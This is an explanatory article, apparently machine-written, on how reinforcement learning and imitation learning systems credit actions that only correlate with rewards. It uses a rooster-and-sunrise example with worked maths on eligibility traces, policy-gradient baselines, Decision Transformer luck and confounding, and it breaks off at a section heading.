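# Spurious causal links in credit assignment: how learning systems mistake correlation for causation, and how background knowledge can discount the mistake

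## What credit assignment is and how the rooster gets it wrong

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each earlier action or event contributed to a later outcome. A chess player who has just lost wants to know which of forty moves lost the game. A computer program that learns from rewards faces the same problem with its own choices, often thousands of them, and the reward rarely shows which choices led to it. Psychologists encounter the problem in animals and statisticians in data, and in both cases the learner can mistakenly credit something that merely accompanied the outcome.

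A false link is the belief that A causes B when A only accompanies or precedes B. The stock example is the rooster who crows every day before the sun comes up and believes that his crowing makes it rise. Science or Not's *Confusing correlation with causation* (2012) calls the habit of inferring causation from such pairings "rooster syndrome", after him.

Both a farmer and the rooster can learn this false link. The farmer may conclude that crowing raises the sun, which is a belief about two events he doesn't control. The rooster may conclude that its own crowing raises the sun, which is a belief about an action and affects what it should do tomorrow. The rooster could test this belief by staying quiet one morning or crowing at odd times. But if it only crows at dawn, and does so every day because of its body clock, it has the same evidence as the farmer.

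### The vocabulary of reward learning

The rooster's version of the problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying things and collecting rewards. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard terms. The program is the agent. At each step it finds itself in a state (the situation as it stands), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which it picks actions in each state. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

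return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return. For the rooster, the state is whatever it can sense of the night, the actions are crowing and staying silent, and the reward is 1 when the sun appears and 0 otherwise.

Minsky (1961) introduced credit assignment to artificial intelligence in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A program that wins a game of chess has made a vast number of internal decisions, and the problem is how to divide the credit among them. Minsky thought that giving each decision an equal share, such as a millionth each for a million decisions, worked only where the decisions were nearly independent of one another. He cited the failure of a program by Friedberg, which tried to learn to write other programs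 by rewarding each instruction whenever the whole program around it worked. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times as long as blind chance would have.

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) notes that some common training methods still give every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same credit, even though one model's answers to competition mathematics problems average about 23,000 tokens. In tasks that run over many turns, these methods give a wrong step at turn three the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound steps after it.

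Credit assignment has a temporal and a structural side, which Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* treats as distinct subproblems. Temporal credit assignment means working out which moment mattered, whether that was the crow at five o'clock, the scratching at four, or the choice of roost the night before. Structural credit assignment means dividing credit among candidates that were present together. The rooster also flapped its wings as it crowed, and some of the credit could belong to the flapping, to any of its muscles, or to any weight in a neural network that stood in for its brain.

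To assign credit over time, many methods rely on recency, giving an action more credit the closer it is to the reward. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, objects that when every step of a sequence is necessary, every step deserves the same credit, and that under the usual rule one late mistake also lowers the credit of the correct actions before it. A rooster's crow comes shortly before sunrise, so a recency rule would give it a large share of the credit for the sunrise.

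### The rooster in numbers

An observer divides each day into 24 one-hour slots, the last of which ends at sunrise. The rooster crows once a day, always in that last slot. Over 30 days, the observer sees 720 slots, of which 30 contain a crow and end in sunrise, and the other 690 have neither.

Two events are correlated when seeing one changes the probability of the other. Sunrise comes at the end of 1 slot in 24, so its probability is about 0.04 in a slot picked at random, but 1 in a slot with a crow. Correlation is symmetric, as *Reasoning about Causation* points out, so if a crow raises the probability of sunrise, sunrise also raises the probability that there was a crow. Causation lacks this symmetry. The crow coming first is only weak evidence that it causes the sunrise, since many other things also come before a sunrise.

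The crow and the sunrise are correlated because they have a common cause, the earth's rotation. The rotation brings the hour before dawn, which triggers the rooster's crow, and then brings the sunrise.

An intervention sets an event from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. Suppose the farmer picks one of the day's 24 hourly slots at random each day, makes the rooster crow in that slot and keeps it quiet in the others. Of thirty such crows, an average of 1.25 fall in the slot before dawn. The probability of sunrise within the hour after a forced crow is therefore 1/24, or about 0.04. The usual notation is P(sunrise | do(crow)) = 1/24, whereas P(sunrise | crow) = 1 when the rooster crows on its own.

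| Over 30 days | Sunrise in slots with a crow | Sunrise in silent slots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooster crows by habit | 30 of 30 (1.00) | 0 of 690 (0.00) | 1.00 |
| Farmer picks the slot by lot (expected counts) | 1.25 of 30 (0.04) | 28.75 of 690 (0.04) | 0.00 |

The last column is the contingency, or delta-P, which is the probability of the outcome with the action minus its probability without it. It is a better measure than a count of successes because it subtracts what happens anyway. Yet in the first row, which uses observation alone, the contingency is 1, the highest possible value. The subtraction fails because the silent slots are at noon and midnight. The right comparison is a silent hour just before dawn, but this rooster always crows then.

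If the rooster oversleeps twice, the contingency over the whole record barely moves, from 1 to 0.997. But within the pre-dawn slot, sunrise now follows 28 crows out of 28 and 2 silences out of 2, a contingency of zero. Those two mornings expose the false link, provided the learner knows which hour it is. If it can sense only that it is dark, and twelve of the slots are dark, it compares 28 out of 28 with 2 out of 332 and still believes that crowing brings the sunrise. So it matters a great deal what information the state includes. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, say the danger is greatest when a system learns from old records or sees only part of the situation.

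Zhang gives the conditions under which a record can support a causal comparison between two actions without an experiment. Both actions must be possible in the same state, and within that state the choice between them must be independent of what the outcome of each would have been. Without these conditions, it can be impossible to tell even whether an action's credit should be positive or negative. In Zhang's proof, a hidden coin flip decides the action, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the reward is always 1. In one world that fits this record, action 0 would have failed on heads and either action would have worked on tails, so action 1 is better by half a point on average. In another, action 1 would have failed on tails and either action would have worked on heads, so action 1 is worse by half a point on average. Both worlds produce the same log of actions and rewards, so no analysis of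 the log can tell them apart.

Why the two probabilities of sunrise differ is easiest to see in equations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, treats an intervention as surgery on a set of equations, each of which stands for one independent mechanism. For the rooster there are two:

- crow = 1 if the slot is the last before dawn, otherwise 0
- sunrise = 1 if the slot is the last before dawn, otherwise 0

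Algebra yields a third equation, sunrise = crow, which holds on every day of the record. Forcing a crow at midnight means replacing the equation for the crow with crow = 1. The equation for sunrise doesn't change, so sunrise still depends only on the slot. The third equation now fails, because it never described a mechanism. Pearl stresses that algebraic rearrangement loses the information needed for this step, since "sunrise = crow" alone doesn't show which equation to replace.

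By Schubert's resulting definition, X has a causal effect on Y if there are two settings of X that, when imposed from outside, give Y different probabilities. Turning the hands of a watch therefore has no causal effect on the time of day. Crowing has no causal effect on sunrise either, because the probability of sunrise is 1/24 whether the rooster is made to crow or kept silent.

### Where false links come from

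False links arise in at least four ways, and a cure for one can be useless against another. (Reversed cause, the other usual suspect, mostly drops out here, because the outcome comes after the action.)

When trials are few, chance alone can produce a spurious correlation. A rooster that crows at random hours will crow in the hour before dawn about once in 24 crows. The probability of doing so three times in a row is 1 in 13,824, so in a district with fourteen thousand such roosters, about one should have a perfect record after three crows. Laboratory pigeons fed on a timer are a famous suspected case of learning from such coincidences. The remedy is more trials. *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* notes that a coin can land heads ten times in a row, but that correlations due to luck become less likely as the sample grows.

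More trials don't help when a common cause produces the correlation. After thirty years of habitual crowing, the contingency is still 1, and the learner has only become surer of it. The same essay gives the example of ice cream and violent crime, which rise together because warm weather drives both. To rule out a common cause, someone has to make the action independent of its usual causes, and the reliable way to do that is to choose the action at random. In a drug study, patients' social circumstances may influence both their choice of treatment and their recovery. Pearl explains that assigning the treatment by coin flip removes the influence on treatment, since nothing about the patient affects the coin. If no one can intervene but someone has recorded the common cause, the learner can instead compare cases in which it had the same value, as with the two lazy mornings.

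Now suppose the crow does bring the hens running, and the rooster always flaps its wings as it crows. Flapping then predicts the hens' arrival perfectly, even though only the crow brings them. This is another case of a common cause, since the rooster's routine produces both the flap and the crow, but it is listed separately because the obvious experiment misses it. If the rooster is made to perform the whole routine at random hours, the hens still come each time, so the flap appears to work as well as the crow. The learner has to try each action without the other. Friedberg's program had no way of doing this, so an idle instruction inside a working program received as much credit as the instructions that produced the result.

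A spurious link can also come from how the data are recorded. If a rooster crows once an hour around the clock and a farmer writes down only the crows that are followed by sunrise, then after 30 days his notebook will contain 30 crows and 30 sunrises but omit 690 crows. Another year of such notes would be just as biased, even if the rooster crowed at random. The farmer needs to count all four combinations, including crows without a sunrise and sunrises without a crow. *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* holds that a correlation has only two possible explanations, coincidence or causation. Selective recording is a third, since the farmer's sample is large and the crowing neither causes the sunrise nor shares a cause with it.

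### A good forecast and a bad instruction

A farmer in a windowless bedroom can expect daylight within an hour of the rooster's usual crow, and he will be right every time. But if he wants an early start and wakes the rooster at two in the morning, it will crow and the sun won't rise any earlier. Pearl uses the same example to explain why causal knowledge matters. If crowing did make the sun rise, people could shorten the night by waking the rooster earlier.

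The farmer's forecast depends on P(sunrise | crow), but his plan depends on P(sunrise | do(crow)). He had the first number right and used it as if it were the second. Pearl describes the same mistake in rule-based computer programs. Given the rules that wet grass means it rained and that breaking a bottle wets the grass, such a program concludes that breaking the bottle means it rained. Finding the grass wet is good evidence of rain, but wetting it does not change the probability of rain.

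The number 1 in the farmer's forecast depended on both the sky and the rooster's habits. Acting on the link changes those habits, so the forecast no longer holds. A false link can therefore last a long time if the learner never acts differently, because the learner never sees it fail.

Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish the two uses in reinforcement learning as prediction, which estimates the return that a fixed policy will bring, and control, which looks for a better policy. If only a sunrise within the hour counts, the rooster that senses only darkness estimates a return of 1 for crowing in the dark and 2/332, or 0.006, for silence. Both predictions are accurate under its present habits. A control step then picks the action with the higher estimate in each state, and since every dark hour looks the same to this bird, it starts crowing all night. Sunrise now follows one dark crow in twelve,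 and the estimate for crowing falls to 0.08. The estimate for silence stays at 0.006 because the bird is never silent in the dark any more, so crowing still looks more than ten times better. If the rooster stayed silent throughout the dark hours, sunrise would also follow one silent hour in twelve, but it will not find that out until it stops crowing.

Not every false link does this much harm. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a task in which the first action alone determines the outcome. Later actions can be part of a good policy while contributing nothing, and an agent that credits them loses nothing as long as the task stays the same. Pignatelli and colleagues regard the ordinary estimates of expected return as measures of correlation, which are easier to learn than causal influence and often sufficient for control, but unreliable when the environment changes. Similarly, the rooster that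 crows only at dawn wrongly credits its crowing for the sunrise but wastes only a little breath.

The learner should remember that sunrise follows crowing, because the link is useful for prediction. But it should not plan to bring about sunrise by making the rooster crow. Some logic-based reasoners therefore use background knowledge to weaken the link when planning, instead of deleting it.

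## How chance coincidences earn credit in reward learning

A rooster that crows at random hours will sometimes crow just before sunrise. Whether it then crows more often depends on its learning rule. Much of reinforcement learning is based on two rules. One estimates the value of each action and spreads the credit for a reward backwards over recent actions. The other directly adjusts the probability of each action. Both give credit to actions that did nothing, but the errors can cancel out if the learner keeps trying other actions.

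### Credit by closeness in time

In temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, the agent keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s. After each step it works out how far off the estimate was:

δ = r + γq(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The error δ is positive when things turned out better than the agent had estimated. On its own, this error corrects only the estimate for the latest action. An eligibility trace extends the correction to earlier ones. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trace for each state-action pair that jumps when the agent visits the pair and then decays exponentially. Usually, the trace rises by 1 at each visit and is multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ is between 0 and 1. Every estimate then changes by αδ times its trace, where α is the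 step size.

Suppose a young rooster drinks at three, scratches at four and crows at five, and the sun rises at six. All its estimates start at zero, the sunrise is worth 1, α is 0.1, γ is 1 and λ is 0.8. The estimates don't change before sunrise, because there is no reward and so no error. At sunrise δ is 1, and the traces are 1 for crowing, 0.8 for scratching and 0.64 for drinking. The rule raises the three estimates to 0.1, 0.08 and 0.064 without testing whether any of these actions had an effect.

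Frequency can matter as well as recency. If the bird senses only that it is dark, and it scratches at two, three and four, the trace for scratching is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95, nearly twice that of the single crow. Some versions prevent this by capping the trace. With a cap of 1, the trace for scratching would be back at 0.8.

In an example from Pignatelli and colleagues, an agent picks up a key, performs hundreds of useless actions, and then reaches a reward behind the door that the key opens. The useless actions near the end get more credit than picking up the key because they are closer in time to the reward. An agent that is still exploring often takes the important action long before the reward, though Pignatelli and colleagues acknowledge that closeness in time may be a reasonable guide once the policy is optimal.

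Repetition can correct the mistake if the rooster tries both actions. Suppose it knows the hour and, over many mornings, sometimes crows at five o'clock and sometimes stays silent. Sunrise follows either way, so both estimates approach 1 and the false preference disappears. But if the rooster always takes the action with the higher estimate, it never tries silence. After the first morning, the estimate is 0.1 for crowing at five and 0 for silence. The rooster crows again, and the estimate for crowing rises to 0.19. Over the following weeks it approaches 1, while the estimate for silence stays at 0. The gap between the estimates, which began with a single coincidence, approaches the largest possible in this example, and later sunrises can't correct it.

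### Return times gradient

Policy-gradient methods do without this comparison of estimates. The policy has adjustable parameters, written θ, and the agent changes them after seeing what its actions brought. Schubert gives the update for REINFORCE, a basic method of this kind from 1992:

θ′ = θ + αG ∇ln π(a|s)

G is the return that followed the action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s. Moving θ in the direction of the gradient, ∇ln π(a|s), makes that action more probable, so a positive return raises the action's probability and a negative return lowers it. As Schubert points out, this basic form credits every action with all the rewards that come after it, even if the action was unnecessary for them or hindered them.

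Now let the rooster make one decision each dawn. It crows with probability p or stays silent, and it gets a reward of 1 from the sunrise either way. Its policy has a single parameter, the logit θ, which sets p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that a logit of 0 means p = 0.5. The derivative of ln p with respect to θ is 1 − p, and that of ln(1 − p) is −p. With a reward of 1:

- crowing changes the logit by +α(1 − p)
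- silence changes the logit by −αp

At p = 0.5 these steps are +α/2 and −α/2. For any p, the mean change is p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp, which is zero, so on average the rooster correctly learns nothing.

An individual rooster's probability of crowing still changes every morning, rising if it crowed and falling if it kept quiet. With α = 1, a large step that makes the effect easy to see, a bird that starts at 0.5 and happens to crow moves to 0.62, then to 0.71 after a second crow and 0.76 after a third. The chance that a bird starting at 0.5 crows on all of its first three mornings or on none of them is 44%, compared with 25% for a bird that doesn't learn.

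The variance of the change is α²p(1 − p), which is 0.25α² at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01α² at p = 0.99. The logit therefore wanders quickly while the bird is undecided and slowly once it has a habit. With α = 0.1, a thousand mornings would typically shift the logit by about 1.6 if the variance stayed at its value for p = 0.5, but by only about 0.3 if it stayed at its value for p = 0.99. Getting from 0.99 back to 0.5 takes a shift of 4.6, so the habit lasts even though the crowing earns nothing.

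After a long run of n crows, the chance of silence the next morning is roughly 1/(αn). Over an endless run these chances would add up to infinity, so the bird is certain to fall silent eventually. But with α = 0.1, one silence lowers the probability of crowing, p, only from 0.99 to 0.989.

### What a baseline removes

The usual fix is to subtract a baseline b, the return the agent already expected, so that the update uses G − b instead of G. Schubert explains that the baseline adds context, so a positive return can still count against an action if the state usually brings more. For the rooster, the right baseline is 1, so G − b is 0 every morning and the update is 0 whether or not the rooster crowed.

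This stops the reinforcement but doesn't undo its earlier effects, so a rooster that had already drifted to p = 0.99 would stay there. An agent also has to estimate its baseline from experience, and some of the effect remains until the estimate is right. With a baseline of 0.9, for example, the steps are a tenth of their former size and their variance is a hundredth of what it was.

Subtracting a baseline is legitimate for the same reason that the rooster's mean change was zero. Take any part of the reward whose average, in a given state, is the same whatever the agent does, and call that average m(s). Its contribution to the expected gradient is

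Σₐ π(a|s) m(s) ∇ln π(a|s)
= m(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s)
= m(s) ∇Σₐ π(a|s)
= m(s) ∇1
= 0

The first step uses the fact that ∇ln π equals ∇π divided by π, so the probabilities cancel. The last steps use the fact that the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, a constant, whose gradient is zero. Put less formally, one action can become more probable only at the expense of the others, so a reward that comes with all of them equally has no direction in which to push the policy. A baseline that depends only on the state can take the place of m(s) in the same lines. Subtracting it therefore removes noise without changing the expected gradient. (More elaborate baselines also use hindsight, or estimates of what other actions would have brought.)

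### When the zero doesn't hold

The proof assumes that the actions come from the policy that the agent is updating. Suppose a young rooster learns instead from a record of an older one, which crowed on eight mornings in ten. The mean change in the young bird's logit is 0.8α(1 − p) − 0.2αp, or α(0.8 − p). This is zero only at p = 0.8, so the young bird drifts towards crowing on eight mornings in ten as well, even though the sunrise that rewards it would have come regardless. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each update by the young bird's probability of the action divided by the older bird's, which makes the mean change zero again.

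The state used in the calculation must also include everything the policy acted on. If a rooster senses only darkness but its body clock determines when it crows, averaging won't remove the false credit crowing gets for the sunrise, because that credit comes from a hidden common cause rather than chance.

The number of trials also matters, because the zero is an average over many mornings under one fixed policy. A rooster at p = 0.5 that makes one update from the average of a hundred mornings moves its logit by about 0.05α, compared with 0.5α for an update from a single morning. If it updates every morning, each step starts from a policy already shifted by earlier chance results, and the steps accumulate into the slow drift described above.

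If the rooster stops exploring altogether, neither more mornings nor a better baseline will help, because at p = 1 the step α(1 − p) is zero and the policy no longer changes. This does no harm while the two actions are equally good. But if the farmer starts giving corn to quiet birds, the rooster won't discover it, because it always crows.

### Baselines and premature commitment

For a long time researchers valued baselines mainly because they reduce variance. The rooster shows that this leaves something out. Baselines of 0 and 2 are equally far from the ideal value of 1 and give updates with the same variance. Yet with a baseline of 2 the effective reward is −1, so each choice makes itself less probable. With α = 1 and a start at p = 0.5, the first mornings look like this:

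| Baseline | Change in logit after a first crow | Variance of the first change | Chance that the first three mornings are alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 9% |

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this difference in problems where the actions do matter. The paper calls the behaviour under a low baseline committal, because the agent soon settles on whatever it has been doing, and the behaviour under a high baseline non-committal. Most of its results concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that, for policies like the rooster's, divides each step by the probability of the action taken, so the steps no longer shrink as the policy becomes more certain. This speeds up learning but makes bad luck more dangerous.

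Chung and colleagues tested an agent that chose among three options with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. At the start it strongly preferred the worst option and had only about a 0.6% chance of choosing the best. The researchers compared the baseline that minimizes variance with baselines 0.5 lower and 0.5 higher, which have the same variance as each other. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, though sometimes slowly. Some of the fifteen runs with each of the other two baselines settled on the option worth 0.7.

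A baseline below 0.7 makes the middling option look like a success each time the agent tries it, so the agent tries it more. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, only the best option counts as a success, and every update raises that option's probability, whichever option the agent picked. Chung and colleagues prove that the least-variance baseline can lead to permanent failure in this problem, while a higher-variance one leads to the best option with probability 1.

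A simpler test had two options, worth 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, so even the worthless option had an effective reward of 1. Out of 100 runs, 5%, 14% or 22% converged on the worthless option, with larger step sizes giving higher shares. Such an agent can keep picking the worthless option forever. Each pick raises the probability of picking it again, and that probability approaches 1 so fast that the product of the probabilities over an endless run stays above zero.

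The same thing happens to the rooster if it uses the natural gradient without a baseline. Starting from p = 0.5 with α = 1, it has a 41% chance of crowing every morning forever and a 41% chance of never crowing. About four roosters in five therefore repeat their first choice forever, and that choice was random. Under the plain update, a run of crows is certain to end eventually. Chung and colleagues likewise prove that the plain update finds the better of the two options in the long run, but they saw it stay near the worse one for a long time when the baseline was negative.

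*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this tendency with the committal rate, which describes how fast the probability of choosing any other action shrinks if the agent happens to draw the same action every time. The rate is the largest power κ for which t^κ times that probability stays bounded as the number of draws t grows. For the rooster without a baseline, the probability of silence shrinks like 1/t under the plain update, so the rate is 1. Under the natural gradient it shrinks exponentially, so the rate is infinite. With a baseline of 1 it doesn't shrink, so the rate is 0. The paper shows that a baseline equal to the average return from the state can ensure that the natural gradient reaches the best policy, and suggests that this is due to weaker commitment rather than lower variance.

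Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task with many steps. An agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach a goal worth 1 in the furthest room, passing nearer goals worth 0.6 and 0.3. With low baselines, the agent's choices became less varied sooner, and it tended to get stuck. With the lowest baseline, it settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With high baselines, it earned more but didn't fully converge on the best route. The experiment supports the idea beyond single decisions, but the proofs don't extend that far. The agent was also given exact values for its actions, which agents in larger tasks don't have.

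As a remedy, they propose that the agent keep trying every action. It draws its actions from a separate policy that gives each one some minimum probability, and it corrects the updates with importance weights. The minimum may shrink over time, as long as it does so more slowly than 1/√t. For single decisions with one best action, they prove that the agent then converges on that action with any bounded baseline. Another common method adds a bonus for varied behaviour, which keeps the policy from becoming certain. This helps prevent the agent from settling on a bad action, but it also stops the agent from fully committing to a good one.

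### Copying the lucky

Some programs, such as the Decision Transformer, learn only from records and treat the whole problem as prediction. The Decision Transformer learns from a log of past episodes to predict which action came next, given the state and the return that the episode went on to earn. A user then enters the desired return, and the program takes the kind of action that went with that return in the log. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that such a program copies lucky actions along with good ones.

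Their example is a log in which an agent chose equally often among three actions. One is safe and always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The remaining action is also a losing gamble, but it never pays exactly 1. Now ask the program for a return of 1. All the safe episodes earned that, and so did half of the episodes with the first gamble. Among the episodes that earned 1, then, two thirds took the safe action and one third gambled. The program chooses in the same proportions, and its average return is

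2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The safe action alone would have earned 1. More data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. The program leaves out the losses by looking only at episodes that ended well, much like the farmer who wrote down only the crows that came before a sunrise.

For the rooster, the same procedure only copies the older bird's habit. If the older bird crowed on eight mornings in ten, and the sun rose on all ten, asking for a sunrise selects every morning in the diary. The program will crow on eight mornings in ten, just as the young bird did when it learned from the diary without importance weights. Copying becomes harmful when luck determines which episodes are selected.

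Paster and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the program reliably reaches a goal if and only if selecting the episodes that reached it leaves the behaviour of the environment unchanged. The gamble fails this condition because it always wins in the selected episodes. A task without randomness meets the condition because repeating the same actions brings the same result. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual tests for these programs, such as Atari games and simulated robots, are deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem. A larger model wouldn't fix the problem, since it would only predict the misleading proportions more accurately.

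Their repair, called ESPER, replaces the return of each episode with an average over similar episodes. A neural network sorts the episodes into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalises those that help predict how the environment responded. Episodes that differ only in luck should therefore end up in the same cluster. The program then learns to predict actions from each cluster's average return. In the gambling example, each cluster could hold the episodes with one action. The wins and losses of the first gamble would then share an average return of −2.5, and requesting a return of 1 would select only the safe action.

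Paster and colleagues tested this on the gamble, on Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to play in the rightmost column, and on a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides and merges numbered tiles. They also tested Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the expected return of each action and so takes losses into account. The highest possible average return in each task was 1, and the best results were:

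| Task | Trained on each episode's own return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 for Connect Four is doubtful, because Paster and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the same program could not average more than 0.2, a win rate of about 60%. The program does worse than ESPER on either figure. In the game 2048, the program trained on raw returns did no better with all of a five-million-step log than with 5% of it, as the argument about proportions would suggest.

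Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the fault, and they used three training runs for each result. They also list weaknesses in ESPER. It has to learn a fairly good model of how the environment responds, and where it can't, the clustering may fail. Its training sets two objectives against each other and can be sensitive to the settings. Results can also vary from run to run, because the same log can be clustered in many ways. CQL needs no clustering and solved the gamble perfectly, so a program can avoid the simplest form of the error by averaging over the losses as well as the wins.

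## How hidden common causes create false links

Averaging over wins and losses can remove the effect of luck from a record, but not the effect of a common cause, because a common cause changes the average itself.

Suppose a deaf farmer gets up early on half of his mornings. On those mornings he lights a lamp, which usually wakes the rooster, and he usually scatters corn. On the other mornings the lamp stays dark, the rooster seldom crows before breakfast and corn seldom appears. The farmer can't hear the rooster, so the crowing has no effect on the corn. After 200 mornings the counts might look like this:

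| Mornings | Corn after a crow | Corn after silence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit (100) | 72 of 80 (0.90) | 18 of 20 (0.90) | 0.00 |
| Lamp dark (100) | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 8 of 80 (0.10) | 0.00 |
| All (200) | 74 of 100 (0.74) | 26 of 100 (0.26) | 0.48 |

A rooster that ignores the lamp learns only the figures in the last row, where crowing seems to raise the chance of corn by 0.48, although its true effect is zero. A hundred times as many mornings would cut the standard error from about 0.06 to about 0.006, but the estimate would still be close to 0.48.

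### The adjustment formula

The remedy is to compare crowing with silence while the lamp is held fixed, and then to average the results. Write A for the action, Y for the outcome and Z for the common cause. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set the ordinary average beside the corrected one:

P(Y | A) = Σ over Z of P(Y | A, Z) P(Z | A)

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ over Z of P(Y | A, Z) P(Z)

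The second line is the adjustment formula, which differs from the first only in its weights. When the rooster crows on its own, the lamp is lit 80% of the time, so the first line gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74. When someone forces the rooster to crow, the crow gives no information about the lamp, which is lit on half of all mornings, so the second line gives 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50. Forced silence also gives 0.50, so the apparent benefit of crowing disappears.

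The formula works only if Z covers every common cause of the action and the outcome. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) lists this condition as "no unmeasured confounders". Both actions must also occur at each value of Z, as Zhang requires of each state.

Z must also not be a result of the action. If the farmer could hear, the crow might wake him, and he would then light the lamp and scatter the corn. The table could contain the same counts, but crowing would now cause the 0.48 increase in the chance of corn, and holding the lamp fixed would hide that effect. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the lamp comes before or after the crow, which the counts don't show.

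If nobody recorded the lamp, only the last row of the table is left and the formula has nothing to sum over. The record then fits more than one causal explanation, as with Zhang's hidden coin flip, and Fokoué adds that neither more data nor a larger model can settle which is true. A hidden common cause can also make a helpful treatment look harmful in the record. In an example from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, doctors reserve an aggressive treatment for patients who seem gravely ill to them, and those patients do badly with or without it.

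A learner without Z can experiment, or it can settle for less than an exact answer. One option is to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced past choices and to work out the best and worst results consistent with that limit. The looser the limit, the wider the range. Another is to use a proxy, a recorded quantity that tends to vary with the hidden one, such as a patient's other illnesses in place of frailty. (A further program in the same survey infers the hidden factor from the events of the episode so far.)

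Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested proxies in three simulated tasks: choosing a drug dose, setting a price and bidding for an advertisement. In the dosing task, each patient had a hidden sensitivity U between 0 and 1, and the right dose was 1 − U. The logs came from a decision-maker with a biased estimate of U. A program that learned from these logs and a noisy reading of U earned an average reward of 0.71 across the three tasks, against 0.43 for a program without the reading. This gain is weaker evidence for causal correction than it looks, because a program without the reading can only prescribe the average dose, so the reading would help even if the logs had no bias. The reading was also quite accurate, with a typical error of 0.1. Even with the reading, estimates of a policy's performance based on the logs had a correlation of only about 0.17 with its true performance.

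### Braking because the brake light is on

In imitation learning, a program learns from recordings of an expert to predict what the expert does in each situation, then acts on its predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving programs that illustrate how this can go wrong. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both programs predict the recorded driver's actions well, but the one that sees the dashboard drives worse on the road because it has learned to brake only when the light is on.

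*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats a road hazard as the common cause of an expert driver's braking and the indicator light. When a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes and the light comes on. A moment later the pedestrian is still there, so the driver is still braking while the light is on.

Suppose, for illustration, that a recording has 1,000 images, the driver brakes five times for 20 images each, and the light shows what the driver did one image earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first image of each braking and the first image after it, so it makes 10 errors and is 99% accurate. But a car that starts with the light off and follows this rule will never brake, because only braking turns on the light.

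The common cause here, the pedestrian, appears in the picture, so the record contains the information the program needs. But training for accurate prediction doesn't make the program use that information when the light predicts the next action nearly as well.

de Haan and colleagues tested this on five tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task the program could see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. In the other version it couldn't. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Programs that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did as well. More data therefore helped in some of these tasks, which fits the fact that the true causes were visible.

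In Pong, the program with the extra information was better at predicting expert moves it hadn't seen in training, yet it scored lower when it played. Testing a program on more recordings of the expert can't expose this fault, because the false cue also predicts the expert's moves in those recordings. The cue fails when the program's own actions start to determine what the program sees.

De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in results that Dequan Wang and colleagues had obtained with driving programs in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some programs received the car's past positions as well as the current view:

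| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The program with more information predicted better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence, though the collision counts varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72 with the extra information, 3.38 ± 2.55 without it), and the comparison doesn't show which part of the history made the driving worse.

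Their repair is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, run it in the task with different subsets, and estimate from the scores how much each input helps. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this search identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, it restored the score to that of a comparable program that had never seen the previous action. The method needs each input to represent a separate factor. When the researchers scrambled the hill-climbing inputs so that each number mixed several factors, the results got worse. They validated the repair only in fairly simple, artificial settings.

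### Slot machines that read the gambler

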